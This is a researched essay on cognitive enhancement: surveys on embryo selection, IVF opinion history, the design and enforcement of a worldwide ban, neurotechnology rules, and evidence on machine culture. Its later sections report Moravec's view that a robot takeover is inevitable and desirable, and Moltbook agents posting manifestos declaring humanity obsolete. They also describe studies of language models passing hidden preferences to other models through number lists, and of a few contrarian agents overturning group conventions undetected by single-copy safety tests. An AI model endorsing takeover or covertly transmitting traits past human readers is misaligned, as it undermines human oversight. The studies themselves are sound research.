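The experiment probably understates the pressure from other users, because it left out the fear of falling behind. Participants read that the service would raise their child's chance of admission to a top college from 3% to 5% however many others used it, but top colleges have a limited number of places. If 9 in 10 families used the service and the colleges still admitted 3% of students, a child whose family used it would have about a 3.1% chance, and a child whose family didn't would have about 1.9%. This is a collective action problem, because nearly all the families would select embryos for almost no gain, and those who abstained would be worse off than before. Parents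 who saw their child's chances fall might react more strongly than people who have only read that a service is popular.

(By the same arithmetic, the benefit of joining shrinks as others join, from about 1.9 percentage points when 1 in 10 families use the service to 1.25 when 9 in 10 do. The pressure would grow only if parents mind losing ground more than they value getting ahead.)

People under 35 put their likelihood of using embryo selection at 48% on average, compared with 43% for the full sample, though they were no more accepting morally. Graduates also averaged 48%, compared with 40% for people without a bachelor's degree. Interest was therefore highest among people young enough to have children and those more likely to be able to afford treatment abroad.

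Meyer and colleagues contrast their 41% acceptance of gene editing with an earlier survey across 185 countries, in which only 18% agreed with using it for intelligence. The comparison is weak because their moral question covered "medical and nonmedical traits" together, and many people who accept editing against disease reject it for intelligence. How likely respondents said they were to use gene editing is better evidence, since that question concerned education alone.

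Even these are weak guides to what people would do. Most couples conceive without IVF, and to have embryos to choose from, they would have to undergo and pay for hormone injections and egg collection. The experiment did not test whether anyone would do that for two extra chances in a hundred. UCLA Anderson Review adds that the survey described a complex technology only briefly, and that better-informed people might answer differently. Surveys could also understate use, since people may be more willing to use something that clinics already sell than to approve of it in a survey, and American clinics now sell embryo selection.

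### Public opinion before and after the first IVF baby

Opinion on IVF tests how well early survey answers predict later ones. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* cites IVF as a case in which fear of a new medical technology faded. Meyer and colleagues report that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 Harris poll, but that a month after the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978, more than 60% supported the procedure and would consider using it.

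The figures in the original reports, reprinted in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), are a little less dramatic. Gallup found that 60% of adults favoured in vitro fertilization, 27% opposed it, and 53% were willing to undergo it if they could not otherwise have a child. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (2003) reports that Gallup interviewed 2,684 people by telephone. Harris polled 1,501 women at almost the same time and found that 52% approved, 24% disapproved and 48% would consider using it.

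It is unclear how far opinion had moved, because the polls asked different questions. The 1969 poll asked whether test-tube babies were against God's will, while Gallup in 1978 asked about an operation that let a husband and wife have a child when it would otherwise be impossible, and a person could have said yes to both. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that there was no turnaround and that the public first reacted to the birth with fascination and approval. The center opposes designer babies and does not want IVF to become a precedent for them, but the 1978 polls support its account of the first reaction.

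Harris also found that 63% of the women would have banned IVF until further tests had established its effect on birth defects. Despite this majority, Congress never passed such a ban, and the first American IVF baby was born in December 1981.

Better evidence of change over time comes from Australia, where pollsters put the same question about helping infertile married couples to about 1,000 people in each of 14 surveys. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan et al., 2003) reports that approval was already 77% in 1981, fell the next year, and reached 86% in 2001. Approval of some more controversial uses rose faster. Between 1993 and 2000, the share who approved of donor sperm rose from 18% to 38% for single women and from 7% to 31% for lesbian women. Approval of commercial surrogacy was 30% in 1993, little different from the 32% for surrogacy in general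 in 1982. Familiarity with IVF may have made some of its extensions more acceptable, but clearly not all of them.

Acceptance of IVF also seems to have grown among American churchgoers, but only modestly. In 1978 Gallup found that 51% of people who had been to church in the past week favoured it. In a May 2024 Gallup poll reported by Illinois Baptist, 63% of weekly churchgoers and 82% of all adults called it morally acceptable.

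This history is a good precedent for editing that would let a couple have a healthy child when they otherwise could not, but a poorer one for enhancement, because IVF offered a child to people who had none and nobody else had to use it to keep up. In 1978, 27% of the women in the Harris poll said they would want to pick their baby's characteristics. Support for editing babies to be more intelligent has not visibly risen over four decades of growing comfort with IVF.

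Opinion on enhancement would also have less reason to change quickly after a first success. When Louise Brown was born healthy in July 1978, anyone could see that IVF had worked. Parents who select or edit an embryo for intelligence will have to wait years before the child can be usefully tested, and even a high score will not show what the child would have scored without the intervention.

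## What a worldwide ban would have to define, detect and punish

Public opposition gives a government a reason to ban enhancement, but officials also need a rule they can apply. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), legal scholars in the United States, drafted such a rule in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, which proposed a worldwide treaty against human cloning and heritable genome editing.

The treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed would require its members to make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm whose DNA someone had deliberately changed. Members would also have to supervise every clinic and laboratory that handles human embryos, and no country could join while exempting itself from a clause. Annas and colleagues wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who hoped to alter the species would first have to get the law changed.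 They thought only an international ban could work, because scientists can move to another country. They called monitoring and enforcement perhaps the hardest part. They suggested a representative body that would publicly denounce violators, but left the remaining details to others.

Governments never adopted this treaty, and they failed to agree even on a narrower one. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against cloning children. Hardly any government defended the practice, but some states insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, and others refused. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*, the committee in charge voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks. In 2005 it backed a non-binding declaration instead. McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reports that one diplomat called the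 declaration's wording intentionally ambiguous.

Fukuyama would start with national law, because he thinks countries can harmonise their rules only once they have some. He expected Asian countries to be the most likely to stay out. His *Gene Regime* (2002) calls for an outright ban on cloning children and a regulator for most other biotechnologies. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?* describes the American agency he had in mind, which would separate therapy from enhancement and have authority over both publicly and privately funded research. In 2006 he and Franco Furger proposed a regulator for reproductive medicine alone. The American Interest's *Beyond Bioethics* (2006) explains that they hoped to give more weight to the moderate majority, whose views had been drowned out by organised lobbies on both sides. Congress has not created either agency.

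The computer scientist Bill Joy went much further in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species because their products might copy themselves out of control. He called for people to give up the dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Under his proposal, scientists would swear an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

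The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that a free society could accept only narrow relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. He argued that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and leave the work to the least responsible people. He also called this "economic suicide" in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect.

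The treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted is narrow in Kurzweil's sense. It bans starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically modified embryo, but not research, so nobody has to decide which knowledge is dangerous. It does not cover drugs, implants or embryo selection, all of which a ban on cognitive enhancement would have to include.

### Three wordings and three hard cases

A ban could define what it prohibits by an intervention's purpose, technique or effect. The table applies one wording of each kind to an implant that restores memory in dementia, an embryo test for intellectual disability, and AI glasses that show the wearer names and facts.

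| | "No one may use medical technology to raise mental ability beyond what health requires" | "No one may put a device in a brain, or select or edit an embryo" | "No one may use technology to give a person mental abilities above the normal human range" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory implant | permitted | forbidden | permitted up to a point |
| Embryo test | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| AI glasses | permitted, if they are not medical | permitted | probably forbidden |

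A ban defined by purpose would allow and forbid what most people want it to, but applying it would depend on judging motives. A surgeon could offer a memory implant to someone with ordinary forgetfulness and call it early treatment. When parents have embryos tested for disability, a company can use the same data to predict IQ, so a court would have to determine why the parents chose one embryo over another.

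A ban defined by technique is much easier to apply, since a surgeon knows whether she has implanted something in a brain. But it would prohibit the implant Casey Harrell uses to speak as well as the typist's upgrade.

The effect wording would leave out almost all embryo selection. A child with an IQ of 105 instead of 100 is still well within the normal range, so clinics could go on selling what they sell now. But it would cover the glasses and probably the phone. Lawmakers could exempt these by testing people without their devices, but that would also exempt an implant with an off switch.

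Combining two criteria helps. The moratorium that Bublitz and colleagues propose applies only to devices that are both implanted and non-medical, so it would not cover Harrell's. They accept that people dispute the line between invasive and non-invasive devices, but think it is clear enough to use. A company could still try to deliver the same benefit with a non-invasive device.

Privacy law already faces the problem of whether to regulate a technology by its technique or by what it does. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, imagines an employer who receives a score rating an applicant as emotionally unstable. If the score comes from a headband that records brain signals, a law on neural data may apply. If software infers it from the applicant's old online posts, that law may not, although the applicant loses the job either way. Horiuchi would regulate any technology used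 to draw conclusions about an identifiable person's mind, whatever data it uses. A ban on enhancement regardless of technique would cover glasses and phones, and few voters would accept it. A ban on implants alone is more realistic, but it would not prevent much enhancement if glasses provide most of the same benefit.

### What an inspector could observe

| | On the person | At the supplier | Lawful explanation |
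|---|---|---|---|
| Pills | traces in urine, usually for days | sales and shipments | a prescription |
| Embryo tests | nothing | DNA files and payments | a test for disease |
| Edited embryos | DNA that neither parent has | editing tools, laboratory records | research |
| Surgical implants | electrodes on an X-ray | operating theatre, trained staff, few makers | a diagnosis |
| External devices | the device, while the person wears it | shops and servers | everyday use |

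Embryo selection is the hardest to detect, because the child has only DNA that the parents could have passed on anyway. Without records from the clinic or the testing company, nobody could prove that a selection took place.

Gene editing leaves evidence in a child's DNA. Every child has about 70 new mutations scattered over some three billion positions, so the odds against a particular one arising by chance are tens of millions to one. Finding several variants linked to intelligence that neither genetic parent carries would be close to proof of editing. But an inspector would need DNA from the child and both genetic parents, because a child conceived with a donor's egg or sperm, or in an affair, would also have variants that the parents raising the child lack.

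Only three children are known to have been born from gene-edited embryos, all edited by He Jiankui. About 130 million children are born each year. If governments screened them all with a test for such editing that wrongly flagged one child in 10,000, they would accuse about 13,000 innocent families a year.

Implants are easy to find but hard to classify as treatment or enhancement, since Harrell's electrodes would look the same on an X-ray if they were in a healthy typist. An inspector would have to rely on a doctor's diagnosis, as baseball does for players who take stimulants. With external devices, the hardware may matter less than the software, which can run on a server in another country.

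Inspectors would therefore do better to watch suppliers than users. Suppose each illegal procedure has a 5% chance of exposing the clinic. A couple who go once face a 5% risk, but a clinic that performs 20 procedures has a 64% chance of exposure (1 − 0.95^20). An early version of the treaty by Annas and colleagues suggested that countries license everyone who provides IVF or screens embryos. Clinics would report the number of resulting births and the children's health for five years. These records would help inspectors notice a clinic whose patients were paying for something other than help having a child.

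### When a penalty deters

A person who cares only about the expected cost will obey a ban if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the ban

If enhancement is worth $100,000 to a couple and the penalty is $500,000, the chance of detection must be above 20% to deter them. At 10%, the expected penalty is only $50,000, which is less than the enhancement is worth to them. Doubling the penalty to $1 million would lower the threshold to 10%, but many couples could not pay it. Criminologists also generally find that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment.

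The condition assumes that offenders keep the benefit. If a court could take it away, they would gain $100,000 only when they escaped detection, and the threshold would fall to 100,000 ÷ 600,000, or about 17%. A court could perhaps order a doctor to disconnect an implant, but nobody can undo the editing of a child's genome, and the child has done nothing wrong.

The calculation changes if one country permits the procedure. Suppose a couple can travel there for $20,000, and their own government has a 2% chance of finding out. Their gain after travel costs is $80,000 and their expected penalty is $10,000, so they come out $70,000 ahead. A 30% detection rate at home would be more than enough to deter them from using a local clinic, but they would go abroad instead. To stop them, their government would have to detect more than 16% of travellers.

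Some governments punish citizens for what they do abroad. In 2024 Italy extended its ban on surrogacy to Italians who arrange it in other countries. Officials can notice when a couple comes home with a baby and a foreign birth certificate, but they cannot tell by looking at a pregnant woman whether her embryo was selected abroad.

Fukuyama thinks leaks of this kind do not matter much. He argues that every country bans murder and people still commit it, yet nobody concludes that the law is pointless. In the same way, he says, an American ban on cloning would still serve its purpose if some Americans had themselves cloned abroad. That is reasonable for cloning, but the analogy is weaker for anything that gives people a competitive advantage, because its use in one country can put pressure on people elsewhere to keep up, which murder does not.

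Companies can also move abroad to avoid restrictions. Fukuyama reports that most German drug and biotechnology companies had moved their laboratories to less restrictive countries, mainly Britain and the United States. Both were already centres of innovation, so Heninger may still be right that few places can replace such a centre. A ban covering both countries would have left the companies with fewer places to go.

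No court can fine a government that refuses to join, so the members would need another penalty, such as the trade restrictions the ozone treaty used. But Fukuyama warns that the World Trade Organization might treat a country's ban on importing cloned embryos as an illegal trade barrier. The members could write an exception into trade law, but this would take another negotiation.

### What governments have done about brain devices

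UNESCO adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025, after negotiations among its 194 member states. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance. According to UNESCO's guide to the recommendation, healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance, and rules on adult enhancement should not worsen inequality. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that the recommendation also calls on states to prohibit pressure on people to enhance themselves and any enhancement that undermines dignity, identity or equal opportunity. Each state decides which enhancements do so. Bublitz and colleagues report that non-medical enhancement was one of the main disputes in the negotiations and that the states could not resolve it.

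Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that laws on science and technology protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that one of its headsets had collected from a former senator. The amendment does not stop anyone from enhancing themselves.

The American state laws work in much the same way. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists laws in Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Collins (2026) explains in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* that these laws mostly add neural data to the sensitive information that consumer privacy law already covers. A company in Colorado could sell a headband that doubled its users' memory, as long as it handled their brain signals properly.

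The European Union has gone further in regulating devices that stimulate the brain from outside the skull. Since 2022 it has placed them in its highest risk category even when they have no medical purpose, and Bublitz and colleagues say the EU bars children from using them. Manufacturers must analyse psychological risks and long-term changes in the brain. The EU put off rules for non-medical implants.

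China has a plan that promotes the brain-computer interface industry and non-binding guidelines that recommend restraint. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024) set strict conditions for research on healthy people using devices that adjust attention, sleep or memory, and recommend tight controls in competitive areas such as education and employment. The section on enhancement covers only devices that need no surgery, so the guidelines neither set conditions for implants in healthy people nor expressly rule them out.

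A year later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025) called for faster adoption of these devices in factories, health care and consumer goods by 2027. *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined several hundred Chinese papers and patents and concluded that China embraces cognitive enhancement as a goal. Papers and patents show what scientists hope for, which may differ from what the government will license, but the ministry's industrial targets support the same conclusion.

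| | Binding | Limit on enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation | no | asks states to protect healthy children and prevent pressure on adults |
| Chile's constitution | yes | none |
| US state laws on neural data | yes | none |
| EU rules on brain stimulation | yes | strict safety rules, and no use by children |
| China's ethics guidelines | no | moderation, strict regulation |
| China's industrial plan | government policy | none among its main targets |

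The closest thing to a ban is a declaration by the Organization of American States. According to Bublitz and colleagues, one of the declaration's principles limits cognitive enhancement to therapy. The declaration is not a treaty, and no country in the table has a law forbidding healthy adults to enhance their minds.

### The price of a ban

A badly worded ban would deprive patients of treatment, and even a careful one could slow medical progress. Few people have Harrell's disease, and sales to healthy customers could help pay for better implants. The EU's rules on brain stimulation also cover devices used only for research, which Bublitz and colleagues note neuroscientists have fiercely criticised.

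A ban would also create black markets, probably larger for some technologies than for others. Yosuke Shimazono estimated in 2007 that about 5–10% of the world's kidney transplants involved organ trade, although Fukuyama lists human organs among the things that governments control effectively. People who want a slightly better memory presumably lack the desperation of those kidney buyers. Stimulant pills already have a large illegal market because they are cheap and easy to hide. Illegal brain surgery would be much rarer, but a patient with an infected implant might be afraid to go to a hospital.

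Both supporters and opponents of a ban appeal to equality. Annas and colleagues feared that genetic alteration could produce a new human subspecies and easily lead to genocide or slavery. Nothing on sale today could do that, but rich families could buy their children a modest advantage. Opponents reply that a ban would leave enhancement to people who can afford to travel.

Even a ban that only the rich can evade may keep rich and poor children closer in average IQ than a subsidised market would. Suppose, with made-up figures, that embryo selection adds five IQ points, and that in an open market 40% of rich families and 5% of poor ones use it. The average gap between rich and poor children then grows by 1.75 points (35% of 5). If a subsidy raises use to 80% and 60%, the gap grows by 1 point. If a ban cuts use to 5% of rich families and no poor ones, the gap grows by 0.25 points.

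But the ban also denies everyone else the gain, which is a great loss if the gain is useful in itself. Savulescu argues that natural abilities are already distributed without regard to fairness. A government that offered enhancement to the least able first could make people more equal than they are now, which a ban cannot do.

### The dispute over catastrophe

Savulescu usually defends enhancement, but in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) he and the philosopher Ingmar Persson warned that it could help destroy humanity. They argue that causing harm is easier than doing good. Anyone with a car could kill several people by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone has a daily chance to save as many. Science makes this worse by letting ever smaller groups kill ever more people. If cognitive enhancement speeds up science, weapons that a few malicious people could use will also arrive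 sooner.

Suppose that only people with an IQ above 145 could design such a weapon. If the average IQ rose by 5.2 points, as with the best of ten embryos in the earlier example, about three times as many people would be above 145. The number of malicious people above 145 would also roughly triple, if they are as intelligent as everyone else, and so would the number of people able to design a vaccine.

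Persson and Savulescu concluded that people urgently need moral enhancement, possibly by biomedical means, to make them more altruistic and fair. But developing it would require the scientific progress that Persson and Savulescu fear.

Elizabeth Fenton replied in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010) that Persson and Savulescu had overstated the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalued its benefits. She argued that better minds could help solve problems that already threaten humanity and could make moral enhancement possible sooner. She concluded that the real threat was failing to enhance. Persson and Savulescu answered in 2011 that even a very small risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight.

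Their disagreement depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from added intelligence, which no enhancement trial has measured. Even if Persson and Savulescu are right, their argument supports abstaining only until moral enhancement arrives. It also applies to anything else that speeds up science, including better schools.

### Licensing and delay

Licensing would allow some uses, forbid others and make suppliers responsible for keeping to the permitted ones. Britain already licenses fertility clinics this way. Clinics are also easier to deter than couples. If a clinic makes $20,000 on an illegal procedure and has a 5% chance of getting caught, a penalty above $400,000 is enough to deter it. Losing its licence could easily cost a busy clinic more than that. At the same 5% chance, deterring a couple who value the procedure at $100,000 would take a penalty of over $2 million.

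The weakness of a licensing system is that a later government can permit new uses without rewriting the law. People who want humanity to forgo enhancement permanently would see this as a serious defect, but those who mainly fear unsafe products would not.

A delay requires even less, because governments would only have to stop sales, not inspect anyone's head. Bublitz and colleagues propose a sales moratorium that would last at least until researchers had developed a Mental Impact Assessment, which they expect to take years. The assessment would test how a device affects thought, feeling and behaviour in realistic use, including subtle changes that ordinary clinical trials miss. They suggest public funding for the tests, because if companies had to pay, only large ones might survive.

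It is hard to decide when a moratorium should end. In 1997 an American advisory commission recommended a moratorium on cloning people. Annas and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that a five-year moratorium would have expired by then, even though scientists still thought cloning was unsafe. A moratorium that lasts until a test is ready avoids that problem, but opponents of the technology can keep asking for a stricter test.

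## Evidence that machines could develop a culture beyond human understanding

Even a perfect ban on enhancing people would not stop machines from improving. Moravec expected machines that could "carry on our cultural evolution, including their own construction", without human help. Machines would then have outcompeted human genes, because culture would no longer depend on the bodies and brains those genes build. In *Superhumanism*, a magazine profile, Platt (1995) reported that Moravec thought robots would reach human-level intelligence by 2040 and considered their takeover both inevitable and desirable.

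His prediction combines several claims that researchers can test separately. For it to come true, machines would have to produce knowledge that people did not give them, pass it to other machines, and build on what they receive until people can no longer understand the result. To do this without people, they would also have to choose which problems to work on and keep their own hardware running.

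*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) offers a framework for studying this possibility. Brinkmann and colleagues define culture as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from one another, and they think it evolves somewhat as species do. Variation supplies different ideas, transmission spreads them, and selection determines which last. In Europe between 1300 and 1600, for example, gunpowder from China added variation, the printing press improved transmission, and a new taste for classical ideals changed selection. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines now affect all three processes.

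Their idea of machine culture is broader than Moravec's because it includes culture that machines only mediate. For example, a song written by a human counts if a recommendation algorithm makes it popular. Moravec's takeover would require machines to write the songs and also be the audience.

### Discoveries in games, and whether people can learn them

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. One of its moves was so unusual that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It rediscovered strategies that people already knew and found better ones. AlphaGo Zero therefore produced knowledge that people had not supplied.

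Professional players then learned from AlphaGo. The quality of their moves, measured with a superhuman program, had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but it rose suddenly after Lee's defeat. Some of the new moves resembled neither the old human style nor AlphaGo's, so the machine's discoveries had also led people to make their own.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested how long a strategy discovered by machines lasts among people once the machines are gone. They paid 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network of linked dots. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people rarely try this because they dislike losing points. In fifteen groups, the first generation was eight people. In another fifteen, it was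 five people and three machine players, which had practised on 1,000 networks in the time people took to practise on six. Four more generations, all human, then learned by watching a player from the previous generation.

Only one of the 600 people in the groups without machines discovered the best strategy. In every group with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and in nine of the fifteen groups it survived to the last generation, whose members had never watched a machine. Between 30% and 50% of the people in these groups could describe it in words. *Sample Project*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports an earlier experiment in which people copied a better solution from an AI, but later learners did not adopt it.

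Brinkmann and colleagues infer that people keep a machine's discovery if they can learn it easily and see that it works better. Some discoveries are hard to learn. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist can, but biologists have not learned to do what it does. They use its predictions without being able to make them, much as most people use a calculator for square roots.

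In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess. They looked for patterns of activity in its neural network that seemed to underlie its plans. They kept only those that contained something absent from human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a new set of puzzles.

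All four grandmasters improved, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Each faced only 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. There was no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. One grandmaster failed to pick up an idea about giving up material to gain space. But their comments suggest real learning. One called a plan of AlphaZero's "not natural" but could still explain why it worked.

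The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some things from a machine that would easily beat them. It is weaker evidence about AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole, because Schut and colleagues discarded the ideas that looked hardest to teach.

### What passes from one model to another

The learners in all these experiments were people, but Moravec's claim requires machines to learn from each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied a simple case using large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. In each round, both partners picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy could see its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention the group.

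Every group settled on a single letter. Three of the four models tested did so within about 15 rounds, and the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

The groups had preferences that the individual copies lacked, so a safety test on a single copy would have missed them. When one model had to choose between Q and M with no memory of earlier rounds, it picked M 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. After two rounds of play the figure was 56.3%, and later rounds reinforced the difference until groups usually settled on M.

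Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to switch the whole group to that letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In the group of 48 where the threshold was 2%, one such agent was enough. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

So language models can form and overturn conventions without anyone directing the group. But the researchers supplied the game, the letters and the reward, and agreeing on a letter adds no knowledge. Nothing in the game allowed a later convention to improve on an earlier one.

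In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference to another through lists of numbers. They told a model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a second model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes showed the same preference for cats, although a person reading the numbers would have found no reference to them.

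Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this channel is fragile. LoRA retrains a model with less computation by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original network unchanged. When the researchers retrained the whole network instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, the original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the question came with the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without that instruction.

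Nief and colleagues studied small models whose inner workings are public. The explanation may not apply to OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how it retrains them. Whatever the explanation, models can pass on traits that a human reader would not notice. So far these are traits like a fondness for wolves, which amount to far less than a body of knowledge.

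### Who was talking on Moltbook

In January 2026 a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents, language models that can act without a person directing each step. Over 150,000 of them registered within three days. They seemed to found a religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and invent a language that people could not read. If the agents had done this on their own, it would have been almost exactly what Moravec predicted.

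*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts on Moltbook to distinguish agents acting alone from those prompted by their owners. The software woke each agent at fixed intervals, usually every four hours or more, so an agent left alone posted fairly regularly, while an owner's prompts broke the rhythm. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% kept a regular rhythm, 54.8% were clearly irregular, and the rest were in between. Li traced six viral episodes to the accounts that started them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

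A security breach helped to confirm the method. It closed the site for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if their owners were paying attention. The method can still be wrong. A faulty server could make an autonomous agent's timing irregular, and an owner could have told an agent with regular timing to preach.

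The agents' conversations were shallow. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, so agents had few chances to develop each other's ideas. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents hardly ever argued and that their votes carried little information. Changing the agents' instructions could alter their behaviour overnight.

*MoltNet* (2026) found stronger signs of a culture. It followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. This is social behaviour of a kind, but the agents may have learned it from the huge amounts of human conversation in their training data, in which case they are passing on human culture. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) likewise found many of the same statistical regularities among agents as in human communities.

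### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for Moravec's view, because the knowledge is new, often important, and other machines can check it. The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the best AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. In the few months before December, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of these problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

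OpenAI's releases show how cheap this has become. In August the company published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the company's estimate that finding them would have cost a customer about $2,000. On 6 October it released 722 more papers on 372 problems, then retracted three and revised 14 within a day (Grossman, 2026, *Mathslopapocalypse*). For comparison, 111 problems on a well-known list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were reclassified as solved in the 20 months to August 2025, including some that people had solved years before (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

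These counts give a deep problem the same weight as a minor one. *Q* (2026), a note from the evaluation group METR, calls the rate of solving listed problems a crude metric. But the solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, so it is no longer plausible that machines solve only questions nobody cared about.

Computers can also check the results. In a proof checker such as Lean, every definition and step must be written in a formal language. A small program then tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and results already accepted. This check doesn't require understanding what the proof is about. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but the statement may be a page long even when the proof is hundreds of pages. All ten August results came with proofs that a computer can check, according to a Forbes report reposted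 by Slashdot.

Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that proof checkers let people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine the results with confidence. The same method would let machines build on each other's work. One model could use another's checked theorem in its own proof, and a third could use the result, without any person needing to read any of it. In the terms of *Machine culture*, the models would supply variation, a shared library would handle transmission, and the checker would do part of the selection.

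Research of this kind still needs people. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a working mathematician, describes how he uses AI models. When one produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the flaw, then reads the argument critically himself. He finds that the models still need considerable supervision and that their agreement does not establish whether a proof is correct.

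### Whether mathematicians can keep up

In September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, signed a declaration on AI in mathematics, which Tao posted on his blog (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but object that AI companies and mathematicians want different things. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that answers alone are of limited use because people who lack understanding cannot work out what to ask next. By October, Tao was warning that AI solves problems faster than people can understand the proofs (Radar Digital, *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI*).

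By a rough calculation, people could fall behind even if they were able to understand each proof. If a specialist needs two weeks to understand one of OpenAI's 722 papers, understanding all of them would take about 28 years of one person's work, or one month for about 330 people. The world has enough mathematicians to do that once. But if a batch of the same size arrived every month, those 330 people would have no time for anything else, and batches ten times as large would require about 3,000 more people. Mathematicians also can't all understand one another's work. Grossman once asked a specialist how many people in the world could understand her work, and she guessed 20 or 30.

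A backlog is different from knowledge that no human could ever grasp. People could clear a backlog by reading faster, having machines explain the proofs, or skipping the less interesting ones. Nobody yet knows whether any of the 2026 proofs would still be beyond a good mathematician after ten years of study, because the proofs are only months old. Machines now outperform people at solving many open problems, but people can probably still follow most solutions they take the time to study.

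### Levy on culture, Shulman on copies

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Levy (2016) argues that people overrate intelligence. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic, and every member of the expedition died. About fifty years later, the explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters on the island because the local Netsilik Inuit taught him how. The British sailors were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they lacked what the Inuit had learned about clothing, hunting and snow houses through many generations of trial and error. Levy concludes that machines relying on processing power alone would be unlikely to outcompete people.

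AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to Levy's argument, since it surpassed centuries of human play without seeing any human games. But it could lose millions of games with almost no harm, whereas an explorer who guesses wrong about winter boots may die. Levy's argument therefore seems strongest where experiments are slow or dangerous, as in much of medicine and politics, and weakest where a computer can check the answer immediately. It is also less reassuring than it was in 2016, because language models learn from human writing and so begin with much of humanity's accumulated culture.

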